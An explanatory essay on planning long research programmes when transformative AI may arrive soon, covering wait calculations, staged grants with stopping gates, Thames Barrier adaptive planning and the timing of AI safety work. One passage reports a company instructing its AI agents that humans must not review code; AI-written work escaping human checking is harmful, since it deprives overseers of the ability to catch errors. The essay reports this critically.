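A new ageing study is less valuable if it repeats an old one. UK Biobank recruited about half a million people between 2006 and 2010 and stored their blood samples. If TAI arrives in 2036, that study will have followed them for at least 26 years, while one that begins now will have only ten years of data. The new study should therefore measure things the old ones missed, or recruit people they left out. It should also freeze more samples than it can afford to analyse, because later instruments may detect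 things that nobody can measure today. Participants need to agree to such uses in advance, since asking them again in 2036 could be slow and some will have died.

Suppose the funder's 100-unit programme is an ageing study, and TAI would stop the study but leave its data usable in half of the interrupted futures. If the data's value rises evenly with each year of follow-up, the average interrupted study is worth about 20 units, counting the futures in which nobody can use the data. This raises the programme's expected value from 36 to about 48, above the two-year project's 45. However, few participants fall ill or die in the early years of an ageing study, so those years provide less to learn from. If the value rises with the square of the years of follow-up instead, the average interrupted study is worth only about 12 units, and the programme's expected value is 43. The funder's choice could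 then depend on whether the applicants can make the first ten years more informative, for example by recruiting some older participants.

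## Starting now or waiting for better AI tools

So far the funder has compared the twenty-year programme with a different, quicker project. The funder could also wait a few years before starting the same programme. If AI tools keep improving, a programme that starts in 2033 might finish before one that starts in 2026.

### The wait calculation

The argument for waiting comes from work on interstellar travel. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, imagined a voyage to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. If ships keep getting faster, people who leave a century from now may overtake those who leave today and settle the destination first. Travellers who expect this have a reason to wait, and if they go on expecting it, nobody ever leaves, which Kennedy called an incentive trap.

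Kennedy also calculated that, if growth continues at about 1.4% a year, the best time for a ship to leave is in about 635 years, for a journey of 145 years (quoted in Futility Closet, *The Incentive Trap*, 2020). A ship that leaves then would arrive before any that leaves earlier or later (Kennedy, *The Wait Calculation*, 2013).

Waiting a year delays departure by a year but shortens the journey by some percentage. If speeds rise by 1% a year, each year of waiting shortens a 500-year journey by about five years, so the travellers should wait. It shortens a 50-year journey by only half a year, so they should go. The delay and the time saved are equal when the journey takes about 100 years. In general, if speeds rise at a rate g per year, the travellers arrive earliest by leaving when the journey would take 1/g years.

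*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, applies the same logic to AI training. A company that wants the best model by a certain date can start training now on today's chips, or start later on better ones and train for less time. The best length for a run is again 1/g years, where g is the yearly rate of improvement. The paper estimates this rate at about 0.28 for chips and 0.54 for training methods, or 0.82 together, so a run should last no more than about 1.2 years. Epoch AI now puts the limit at about nine months, based on newer estimates of both rates.

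### Fixed and compressible work

A research programme differs from a starship because better tools speed up only some of the work. Let F be the years that tools cannot shorten, such as breeding seasons, and C the years that they can, at today's speed. If tools improve at a rate g, and the programme starts after a wait of w years with the best tools then available, it finishes after:

w + F + Ce^(−gw) years

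The last term is the compressible work that remains after the wait. At g = 0.1, it shrinks by almost 10% a year and halves in about seven years. The first year of waiting adds a year and removes roughly gC years of work, so waiting makes the project finish sooner only if gC is above 1. In that case, the best wait is ln(gC)/g years, which leaves 1/g years of compressible work.

The table shows two programmes that would each take twenty years if they began now, with g = 0.1.

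| Wait | Finish if all 20 years are compressible | Finish if 5 years are compressible and 15 are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Year 20 | Year 20 |
| 3 years | Year 17.8 | Year 21.7 |
| 7 years | Year 16.9 | Year 24.5 |
| 10 years | Year 17.4 | Year 26.8 |
| 15 years | Year 19.5 | Year 31.1 |

In the first programme, gC is 2, and waiting about seven years brings the finish forward by three years. In the second, gC is 0.5, so any wait delays the finish.

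Even in the first programme, the gain from waiting is modest. At a 5% annual hazard, finishing three years earlier raises the chance of completing the work before TAI arrives from 36% to 42%. This helps if all the programme's value comes at the end. If its 100 units of value come evenly over the years of work, waiting lowers the expected value from 61 units to about 53, because the programme delivers nothing for the first seven years.

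Someone might wait for a sudden leap in AI rather than for steady improvement. Kennedy advised against waiting for such a leap in space travel. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, quotes him as saying that growth is the sum of progress in many areas, and that a discovery in one of them is unlikely to change the overall rate suddenly. His reason is weaker for AI, where a single technology might speed up most kinds of research. But a planner who expects such a leap should also forecast it as a possible deadline event, since AI that could do twelve years of research in a month might also end the need for the programme.

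### Changing tools on the way

The wait calculation assumes, as Kennedy writes, that the voyagers' technology stays as it was once they leave. This is reasonable for a starship, which cannot get a new engine mid-voyage. It is usually wrong for research, because a programme that starts in 2026 can use the AI tools of 2030 when they arrive.

This reverses the result for the first programme in the table. Waiting always delays a programme that can upgrade freely. If the first programme starts now and always uses the latest tools, it does a year's worth of today's work in the first year, twice as much in the seventh, and so on, finishing about eleven years from now. If it waits seven years and then does the same, it finishes about fourteen years from now.

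Waiting still saves money. The programme needs eleven years of salaries if it starts now and seven if it waits. If TAI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, waiting lowers the chance of finishing before TAI from 57% to 49%. But it also cuts expected spending by about half, from 8.4 years of salaries to 4.1, partly because the funder pays nothing if TAI arrives during the wait. A funder with other good uses for the money could reasonably choose to wait. These figures apply only to entirely compressible work, though, and they leave out anything useful the programme would have produced along the way.

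A project has reason to wait only for improvements it could not adopt after starting, as Sevilla and colleagues' calculations for AI training runs illustrate. If budgets are growing and a company has to keep the chips it starts with, they calculate that a run should last at most nine months, because waiting brings both better chips and more money. If the company can spend new money on new chips during the run, the limit rises to 3.6 years, because it no longer has to wait for the larger budget. The limit falls back to about ten months if training methods also improve and the company cannot change its method partway through.

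Research programmes can often change more than their planners expect. In a discussion of *The longest training run*, one commenter cites the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read all of human DNA. It began in 1990, and in 1998 a private rival set out to overtake it using a faster approach. The public project changed how it worked, and the two finished their first drafts at about the same time.

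A long follow-up study is harder to upgrade. If researchers measure stress in wild birds one way for six years and then switch to a better method, they may not be able to tell whether the birds changed or the measurements did. They can compare the two methods by using both for a season, which costs more but is much better than waiting six years for the new method. It is harder to change which animals they recruited in the first year. A planner should therefore ask which early decisions would be hard to reverse, and consider waiting only for tools that would improve those decisions.

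### The advice to delay engineering-heavy research

Early in 2025, one AI safety researcher made a New Year's resolution not to start any large project without a clear reason for doing it now. The rule of thumb was that AI would halve a project's coding time each year. By that reasoning, a researcher starting serious technical work should first explain why it can't wait two years, when it would take a quarter of the engineering effort.

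Suppose a project needs twelve months of coding with today's tools. A researcher who starts now finishes in month 12. One who waits a year needs six months of coding and finishes in month 18, and one who waits two years needs three months and finishes in month 27. Waiting therefore saves labour but delays the result. It suits a researcher with more ideas than time, who can spend the saved months on something else.

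The same researcher looked back at five papers from 2024 and concluded that half of them had come at the wrong time, though the individual verdicts are closer to two in five. One of the two described a competition in which teams attacked and defended language models. Most of the work had gone into building the platform, and the models were soon out of date, so a later version would have taken less work and been more relevant. The other proposed a way to check AI forecasters for consistency. It ran to 56 pages and needed a lot of engineering, but AI forecasters were not yet good enough for anyone to use it much, so a quick fifteen-page version might have been enough.

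The other three papers were worth doing early. One revealed a way to steal part of a commercial language model, and security flaws should be disclosed without waiting for better tools. Another found a simple mechanism behind models' refusals to answer, which other researchers soon built on. The third was a survey that people working on AI safety used as a reference.

The researcher argued for starting early on work that unblocks other people, informs a current policy debate, or teaches skills that will stay useful. The same goes for a paper that introduces a new research agenda, because it needs time to persuade people. Most of these reasons apply well to the twenty-year programme, since a new field consists largely of people who have learned the same skills and persuaded others to join them.

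One person's audit of their own papers is weak evidence about research in general, and it is easier to see in hindsight that a paper came too early. The audit also cannot show what the researcher would have learned less well by waiting. It is still useful to ask whether a single task should wait, but the case for postponing a whole programme is much weaker.

Some safety researchers would go further and save their effort for a sprint just before AI becomes too powerful to control, when their AI tools will be at their best. One difficulty is that nobody knows when that moment will come, and anyone who waits even slightly too long gets no use from the effort they saved.

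### Cheaper code and slower checking

The researcher's rule underestimated what AI could do with some software by the middle of 2026. Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, was written in a language called Zig. Its developers kept having to fix the same kinds of memory error, many of which another language, Rust, prevents automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines in eleven days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year.

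Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the old code. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

If Sumner's estimate is right, AI cut the time by a factor of more than thirty. If the time had halved every year since early 2025, it would have fallen by a factor of less than three. But Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and no second team did the job by hand for comparison. He also says his team would never have spent a year on it, so the port is better evidence that AI made a new project worthwhile than of how long an existing plan would now take.

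The task also suited AI unusually well. Claude had a working program to translate and a set of tests, with more than a million checks, that worked whatever language the program was written in. Bun's developers had built up both since 2021. If they had waited for better tools before starting, Claude would have had nothing to translate and no tests to check the result.

Sumner writes that until very recently, a project like Bun could not change its programming language. If AI can now port such a project to another language in days, a team has less reason to delay starting until it knows which tools are best.

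Even here, checking took longer than writing. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May. The team then put it through eleven rounds of security review and fixed 19 faults that the translation had introduced. Anthropic began using the new version in its coding tool, Claude Code, on 17 June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found evidence of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code, but on 19 July Bun's latest regular release was still the old version.

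Checking has become a problem for ordinary software teams too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews.

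The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they began using AI, adjusting for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is that AI use raised output by a factor of about 1.5. They think this is probably higher than a typical company would see, because this one was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. The gain was much smaller in old code than in new code.

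The company had three times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. The share of changes that the company had to undo did not rise, which is reassuring, but He and colleagues warn that this measure would not capture slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

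*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a software company's data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose by 91%. Some companies have responded by giving up human review. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the software company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that humans must not review code.

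A company can take that risk with a program whose faults soon become obvious. It is a worse idea in research, where a wrong result may look exactly like a right one. Someone planning a study should therefore estimate human checking separately from coding. Suppose a task takes eight months of coding and four of checking. If coding time halves each year and checking time stays the same, the task would take six months if started two years from now, instead of twelve today. Applying the rule of thumb to the whole task would predict three months.

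The planner also has to separate engineering from deciding what to study. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) argues that AI is ready to take over the engineering of today's AI systems. He is less sure about original ideas, and says only that models may become creative enough if present trends continue. A programme made up mainly of engineering has a lot of compressible work (C), while one that depends on new ideas may have less than its planners hope.

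### What to do first

Most long programmes include some steps that take a fixed time and others that better AI tools could shorten, so the funder rarely has to choose between starting everything now and delaying everything. Applicants can begin the fixed-time steps now and leave the others until the tools improve.

The programme in the earlier example needs twelve years of desk work and eight years of fieldwork that AI cannot shorten. Suppose its small team can do only one kind of work at a time, and AI improves at g = 0.1. If the team does the desk work first, that takes about eight years, and the programme ends in year 16. If it does the fieldwork first, the desk work takes only about four years, and the programme ends in year 12. At a 5% annual hazard, doing the fieldwork first raises the chance of finishing before TAI from 44% to 53%.

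The team cannot leave all the desk work until last, because it has to know what to measure before it goes into the field. If two of the twelve years of desk work have to come first, the programme ends in year 13, still three years earlier than if all the desk work came first. The team should also analyse a small sample after the first season, even with clumsy tools. Otherwise, a broken sensor or a badly worded form could spoil eight years of data before anyone noticed.

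When the two kinds of work need different people, they can go on at the same time, so the team gains less from changing the order. It should still put off the largest programming tasks until it needs the results. For example, it might write down now what a program has to do and how to test it, then have AI build the program in year seven. But it should submit permit applications in the first month, because the permit office may take a year no matter what software the applicants use.

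## Starting small and keeping the right to continue

Starting with a few cheap steps also lets the funder postpone the larger decision. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to decide later, with more information. The formulas so far don't include it.

### Option value in economics

The idea comes partly from arguments about wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there later, but one that floods the valley cannot undo the damage if it later learns how much people valued it. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that this difference adds to the value of leaving the land alone, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks. Twenty years later, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a similar case about business investment. A company cannot recover most of what it spends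 on a factory, so it may do better to wait even if the factory looks profitable today.

Arrow and Fisher used the term quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo, and the planner can expect to learn something while waiting.

In both of these cases, keeping the option open means doing nothing for now. The funder of a long programme is instead considering a small start, which costs money. This makes sense only if the funder will have a real choice later and will receive useful information before making it. Being unprepared must also put the funder at a disadvantage. If the funder could do nothing for five years and then begin just as easily, there would be no reason to pay for the first stage.

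### An inspectorate in two stages

Suppose a funder is considering a new international inspectorate for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses. Its founders expect to need twenty years to write the rules, train inspectors and persuade governments to let them in. The full cost is 100 units, and a working inspectorate in year 20 would be worth 300. The funder sees a 70% chance that transformative AI comes first and leaves the work worthless. Committing the whole sum now therefore has an expected value of 0.3 × 300 − 100 = −10, so the funder should refuse.

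But the first five years cost only 10 of the 100. That money pays for a draft of the rules, a dozen trained inspectors and some trial visits to laboratories that volunteer. At the end of year five, the funder looks for a signal that TAI will arrive before the programme ends. Let d be the probability that the funder sees this signal in time, given that TAI will come first. For now, assume there are no false alarms.

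```
Pay 10 for years 1 to 5
|
+-- TAI will not come first (30%)
|      no signal: pay 90 more, receive 300        net +200
|
+-- TAI will come first (70%)
       |
       +-- signal seen (d): stop                  net  -10
       |
       +-- signal missed (1 - d): pay 90 more,
           receive nothing                        net -100
```

Weighting each outcome by its probability gives:

Value = −10 + 0.3 × 210 − 0.7 × (1 − d) × 90 = −10 + 63d

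If d is 0.8, the staged programme is worth about 40 units, with the same cost, payoff and odds of TAI as before. Its value is negative if d is below about 0.16, and at d = 0 it is −10, the same as committing now.

False alarms lower the value as fast as correct warnings raise it. If the signal also appears in a share f of the futures where the programme would have succeeded, the value becomes −10 + 63(d − f). A signal that appears in 80% of the bad futures and 70% of the good ones is almost useless, and leaves the programme worth about −4. Alarming news about AI may well be such a signal, since it could appear in nearly every future.

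A small start is worth more than waiting once the delay is counted. At d = 0.8, the small start is worth 40. Waiting five years, looking for the same signal and then beginning would be worth 46 if the funder lost no time by it, but the inspectorate would then open in year 25. A 70% chance of TAI within twenty years is equivalent to a hazard of about 5.8% a year, which leaves only a 22% chance that the inspectorate opens before TAI arrives. With the delay included, waiting is worth about 29, which is 11 less than the small start.

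### Whether any warning would come

The weak point in this calculation is the value of d. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that the uncertainty about AI will probably last until people have time only for knee-jerk responses. If he is right, a funder in year five will probably be as unsure as a funder today. With a d of 0.1, the staged programme is worth −4, so starting small still loses money, though less than committing to the whole project at once.

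Ord was arguing against governments that put off preparing for TAI until they know when it will come, and his objection to them is very strong. It is weaker against a funder who wants to know when to stop, because a funder can end a grant quickly, with a letter and perhaps six months' pay for the staff.

Even a funder who never gets a warning will notice if TAI has arrived. At a hazard of 5.8% a year, TAI arrives within the first five years in about 26 of 100 futures. These make up 37% of the futures in which TAI comes first, so d is at least 0.37 and the staged programme is worth about 13. With Ord's one-in-five chance of TAI within five years, the programme is worth about 8.

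Adding more payment dates increases the programme's value further. Suppose the funder pays 10 at the start and 30 at the beginning of years six, eleven and sixteen, and stops only if TAI has already arrived. The expected cost falls from 100 to about 61. The expected payoff is still 90, so the programme is worth about 29 without anyone making a forecast.

This saving matters only if money can still do some good after TAI. If everyone is dead, or so rich that an extra grant makes no difference, the unspent 30 units are worth nothing. But then committing to the later payments gives up nothing of value either, so the committed programme is also worth about 29. The original figure of −10 is right only for a funder who must hand over the money now, or who would have a good use for it after TAI.

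The other reply to Ord is that the funder can learn about the project as well as about AI. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that governments will let the inspectors in, even if TAI never comes, and the inspectorate is worth 600 if they do. Committing now is still worth −10. If the trial visits show by year five whether governments will admit the inspectors, the funder can stop if they won't, and if they will, spend the remaining 90 units on a 30% chance of 600. The staged programme is then worth 35, even if the funder learns nothing about AI. Five years of trial visits would not give such a clear answer, but they would probably reveal more about governments than about AI timelines.

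So Ord's objection is a good reason not to count on early warning, though it does not make the right to stop worthless. Setting d = 0.8 is much too hopeful for most programmes.

### Signals for stopping

For a time, the obvious signal was METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete. It is a single number published by an independent organisation, and it had risen fairly steadily for years. In 2025, a planner could have written that the programme would stop if the horizon reached a month of human work.

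By the middle of 2026 nobody could have applied that rule. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at "at least 16 hours", and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly ten times that limit. Redwood Research found that the horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task.

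A planner can learn from this that a signal needs room to rise beyond the level that would trigger a decision, and that a stopping rule needs a substitute measurement in case the first one fails. A funder cannot be sure that anyone in 2031 will repeat METR's later study of Anthropic, so it may not serve as that substitute.

The signal also has to distinguish futures with TAI before year 20 from futures without it. Spending on AI is one candidate. If Demski is right that progress depends on spending that cannot keep growing past about 2030, a funder in 2031 could check whether spending had stopped growing and whether AI progress had slowed.

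Signals close to the project's deadline event are usually better. The inspectorate loses its purpose if AI systems start monitoring laboratories more cheaply than inspectors can, or if governments stop making such decisions themselves. The founders would hear about either change from the laboratories and ministries they already visit. These signals may come late, but as the earlier calculation shows, a late signal is still useful to someone who only has to stop paying.

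At a constant annual hazard of 5.8%, a twenty-year programme has a 30% chance of finishing before TAI when it starts. If five years pass without TAI, the chance rises to 41%, because only fifteen years remain. It rises further if the funder began unsure of the hazard, because five years without TAI are evidence that the hazard is lower.

### Counting the option once

The funder's estimate that the staged programme is worth 40 units already includes the value of being able to stop in the bad futures. It is easy to count that value twice in a grant report by saying that the programme has a good expected value and also creates useful options for the future, if both claims refer to the right to stop in year five.

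The terminology makes this mistake easier to make. Arrow and Fisher's measure differs from Dixit and Pindyck's. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two are related, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) gives the exact relation. Arrow and Fisher's is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to keep the option open, while Dixit and Pindyck's is the net value of keeping it open.

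In the inspectorate example with d = 0.8, the first measure is 50, because the signal raises the value of the staged programme from −10 to 40. The second is 40, because a funder without the right to stop would refuse the programme and get zero. A planner who added either number to the programme's 40 units would roughly double its apparent value.

The alternative use of the money may also come in stages. If a funder counts the value of being able to stop the long programme, but treats a two-year project as if nobody could cancel it after six months, the comparison unfairly favours the long programme. The difference will usually be small, because a two-year project leaves less time to learn anything and less money to save by stopping.

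However, an option can have value that the original calculation left out. If the trained inspectors could also work on another treaty that the funder has not considered, that possibility adds value. The planner should then name the treaty and say how likely it is to need the inspectors, as with any other interim result.

### Reopening a closed field

People who want to keep a small field alive often argue that it would be hard to restart. This matters because the difficulty of restarting determines how much a funder loses by being unprepared. If a funder could close the inspectorate project today and resume it in five years as if it had never closed, waiting would be better than starting small by about six units. If reopening takes five years, starting small is better by about eleven.

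Some stopped projects have been expensive to restart. The United States produced a secret material known as Fogbank for its nuclear warheads until about 1989. When it needed more some years later, it had kept few records of the process and most of the people who knew it had left, so restoring production took years. But Fogbank is close to the worst case, because secrecy prevented anyone outside the program from preserving the knowledge.

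AI systems can quickly read the papers an academic field leaves behind, but they cannot restore a broken series of measurements, or the trust of an official who agreed to a trial visit and then never heard from the inspectors again. People who have left for other careers may not come back. The claim is therefore plausible for the inspectorate but less so for a field of pure theory, and the funder should ask exactly what would be lost.

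A funder may have reason to give a smaller grant than the applicants want. Suppose a caretaker team costing 2 units could keep the drafts, the contacts and a few of the staff, so that a restart in year five would delay the programme by two years instead of five. If the rest of the programme then cost 98 units and d were still 0.8, this plan would be worth about 37, compared with 40 for the full first stage. A funder with little money, or with many fields to maintain, could reasonably prefer the caretaker team.

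Another funder might also keep the field going. The field would then survive the end of one grant, so the first funder's 10 units would buy much less of the option to continue than the calculation suggests.

### The Thames Estuary plan

London's flood defences have a long public record of planning in stages. The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates that closes the river when a storm tide threatens the city. According to The Greenwich Wire (2026), pressure for a barrier followed a catastrophic flood in 1953, planners chose the site in the late 1960s, and the Queen opened it in 1984. The builders expected the barrier to last until 2030, and the Environment Agency, which runs it, later extended its expected life to 2070.

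Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, so the agency has not yet decided what will replace the barrier. Its plan, Thames Estuary 2100, uses a method called adaptive pathways. Planners draw up several sequences of measures for the century, designed so that they can switch between them as they learn more. For each large measure, they estimate when the estuary will need it and subtract the lead time, the years it takes to design, approve and build it. The result is the decision point, the latest date by which they must choose.

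Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* emphasises that planners must define these points before the impact arrives. In the meantime, they watch indicators such as sea level and the condition of the walls. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (2008) says that a significant change in the indicators forces a review, after which the planners may keep the chosen option and change only its timing.

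The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options, including upgrading the present barrier and building new barriers further downstream. The agency will choose by 2040 so that the new defences can operate by 2070. Four of the seven options have very similar balances of costs and benefits. A barrier with locks and a second set of gates costs more. The agency cannot justify one on current projections, although it expects to need one by 2120.

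Keeping these options open costs money now. A new barrier needs land on the riverbank, where demand is very high, and a site can't be used once it is covered with houses. The agency therefore needs rights to land for every option until it chooses one. Holding those rights is the equivalent of the inspectorate's first 10 units.

The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the first full update, which brought the choice of a barrier forward from 2050 to 2040 and the deadline for raising the walls upstream from 2065 to 2050. The agency also increased the time allowed for planning the work downstream from five years to between ten and fifteen. Two options had originally looked best, but the costs and benefits of the different options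 had since moved closer together, so the agency kept all the options open.

Brand and Haigh explain that the barrier should close no more than about 50 times a year on average, because engineers need the rest of the time for maintenance. Anyone can check this limit in the plan by counting closures, and officials don't need to agree on a climate model first.

In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire, citing the Financial Times, reported that Thames Barrier closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. Officials had told ministers that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one could take up to 30 years to build and would cost at least £20 billion. That is more than the £16.2 billion that the Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* gives for the whole plan from 2023 to 2100.

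If the work takes thirty years, a barrier chosen in 2040 would be ready in 2070, and one needed by 2055 would have had to be chosen by 2025. The agency may already have missed the date for deciding while it was keeping its options open. It can gain some time by raising the walls upstream, which would let it close the barrier less often. But a planner can lose an option without deciding to give it up if the lead time is longer than expected or the need comes sooner.

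AI forecasts are a less reliable signal for planners than sea level. Sea level in the estuary has risen over a century of measurements, while some respected AI forecasts moved by a year or more within three months in 2026. But the inspectorate's funder needs only enough warning to cancel the next payment, whereas London needs decades because it has to build something enormous. A planner should still copy the agency's habit of working back from lead times, especially for any step that expands the programme.

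### Gates that can stop a programme

A stage gate is a date on which the programme ends unless someone approves the next payment. To set one, the funder needs to know the minimum probability of success that would make the rest of the programme worth its cost. For the inspectorate, that probability is the remaining cost divided by 300.

| Decision | Still to pay | Chance of finishing needed to commit the rest | Chance of finishing if TAI has not come, 5.8% hazard |
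|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 33% | 30% |
| Year 5 | 90 | 30% | 41% |
| Year 10 | 60 | 20% | 55% |
| Year 15 | 30 | 10% | 74% |

The calculation leaves out money already spent, because stopping cannot recover it. The minimum chance needed to continue falls at every gate while the chance of finishing rises, so a sound programme should usually pass its later gates, and the first gate matters most. The third column is also slightly too strict, because a funder at year five is paying for only the next five years. If the funder can also stop at years ten and fifteen, a chance of about 19% would be enough.

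A written gate for the inspectorate might look like this. As before, the details are invented.

| Part of the gate | Entry for year 5 |
|---|---|
| Payment at stake | 30 units, for years 6 to 10 |
| Evidence about AI | Three outside forecasters estimate the chance that the inspectorate opens before AI makes it pointless |
| Evidence about the project | Number of governments that have allowed a trial visit |
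| Stopping rule | The median estimate is below 20%, or fewer than three governments have allowed a visit |
| Who decides | Two people who did not approve the first grant and do not work with the founders |
| If they do not decide | The grant ends |
| After stopping | Six months' pay, publication of the draft rules and visit records, and the unspent money goes to a named alternative |

Gates usually fail by never stopping a project. By year five, the founders have colleagues who depend on them, and the programme officer has praised the project to the board several times. The evidence is nearly always mixed. Renewing the grant disappoints nobody at the meeting, while stopping it means several unpleasant conversations, so the board gives the programme one more year and agrees to review it again.

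Failing to act on the signal reduces the option value even when the signal is good. If the funder would see the signal in 80% of the bad futures but acts on it only half the time, the effective d is 0.4, and the inspectorate is worth 15 units instead of 40. If the funder acts less than about one time in five, the staged programme has negative value. A funder who knows that they never cancel grants should assess the programme as if they were committing its full cost from the start.

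The template is meant to make stopping easier. The grant ends by default, so nobody has to propose stopping it. The named alternative gives someone a reason to want the money back, and the six months' pay makes it less cruel to say no. The numbers can still be the wrong ones, as METR's horizon would have been, so the two deciders should be able to overrule them. But they should have to explain why in writing, and say what they would need to see next time to stop.

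A gate is hard to judge by its record alone, because a programme that passes every gate may simply be good, and a funder with only a few long programmes might go twenty years without cancelling one. A better test is to ask, before the first payment, for a realistic description of year five in which the funder would decide not to continue. If the applicants and the funder cannot agree on one, they are in effect deciding on the full 100 units now, and the inspectorate is worth −10.

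## Comparing the long project with quicker work

A long programme can still be a funder's best option after discounting for every risk described so far. At a 5% annual hazard, the value of the twenty-year programme falls from 100 units to 36, which is still more than a quick project worth 30.

The value of a quick project can depend on when TAI arrives, even if the project finishes first. Work on AI safety, for example, may do far more good if TAI arrives in four years than if it arrives in forty. The examples so far have assumed that the value stays the same, which is roughly right for a vaccination campaign but wrong for safety work.

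### Leverage

Leverage is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline is correct. To compare two projects, the planner estimates the leverage of each on every timeline, multiplies it by the probability of that timeline, and adds up the results for each project.

Suppose the funder's alternative is a safety project that takes a few months. The table shows its value first if it does the same amount of good whenever transformative AI arrives, and then if it does three times as much good on early timelines and a third as much on late ones.

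| When TAI arrives | Probability | Long programme | Safety project, same value throughout | Safety project, more valuable early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 35% | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| In 5 to 20 years | 30% | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| After 20 years | 35% | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Expected value | | 35 | 30 | 44 |

The long programme is the better choice if the safety project's value stays constant over time, but the worse choice if the safety project is worth more early on. The forecast and the long programme are the same in both cases.

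This adjustment applies only to work whose value depends on the date. If the alternative were a campaign for better conditions for farmed hens, the funder would have no reason to triple its value on early timelines. The funder also should not assign a lower value to a study of wild birds just because AI safety will be a crowded field by 2046.

### Ord and Cotton-Barratt on timing

Much of the theory dates from when TAI seemed further away. In a 2014 essay on the timing of work against existential risk, Ord argued that people see the near future more clearly than the distant future. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn later that another risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much if done at that time instead of later.

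Other work is worth more when it comes early. Ord lists changing course, improving one's own skills or organisation, and recruiting people who recruit others. An early hour of recruiting might produce a hundred later hours of work. He also mentions serial depth, meaning that some research has many stages that must be done in order. Serial depth is the reason most relevant to a twenty-year programme, but he was less certain of it than of the others because the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

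By this reasoning, the funder's applicants should start recruiting and training people now but put off choosing their detailed research questions. In 2014, however, Ord was relying on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, more than 25 years away. His own median for TAI is now 2038, about twelve years away, so his argument gives much less reason to delay direct work than it did then.

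Ord later added a note crediting Owen Cotton-Barratt with an important argument for doing some direct work early. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) starts from uncertainty about how hard the problem of AI safety is. It might take a hundred researcher-years to solve, or a hundred thousand. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work, so each doubling adds about the same amount. An extra researcher-year therefore raises the chance about ten times as much when the total is 100 researcher-years as when it is 1,000. If AI comes soon, the total will be small, so extra work will add more.

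Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the fifty years after that:

Value of work on "soon" ÷ value of work on "later" = P × N × R

P is how likely the soon case is relative to the later one. N is how relevant today's work would be to the soon case relative to the later one. R is how much total work the later problem will have received relative to the soon one. A few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave estimates, with medians of 0.22 for P, 1.5 for N and 10 for R. By these estimates, work on the soon case is about three times as valuable as work on the later one, even though the soon case is less than a quarter as likely.

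A second model assumed that work attracts more work, so that a 1% increase in effort today leaves the total 1% higher permanently. Under this assumption, the growth of the later field no longer reduces the value of adding to it today, and the model estimated that work on the later case was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models.

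The inputs were so uncertain that the first model gives about 0.1 with everyone's lowest estimates and about 150 with everyone's highest. The probabilities have also changed since 2015. If someone now thinks the two periods are equally likely but keeps the other medians, the first model gives 15 and the second gives 3, so both favour the soon case. The other medians are probably out of date too, because many more people now work on AI safety.

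### The case for short timelines

The main reason to favour work aimed at short timelines is neglectedness, meaning that the problem will have received little work. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, commenting on Ord's essay for Forethought, gives several other reasons. He thinks short timelines are riskier, and that riskier worlds usually offer more to gain. Work is also easier to aim at a world that still resembles this one, because people know which companies and politicians matter. He expects work aimed at short timelines to be fairly useful if TAI comes late, and work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if it comes early.

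A high risk is a reason to act only if somebody can reduce it. A person who thinks that TAI in 2027 would end in disaster whatever anyone did should pay more attention to later dates, when action could still prevent one. A person who thinks the danger is small overall, and comes mostly from an unexpectedly early arrival, should pay more attention to early dates.

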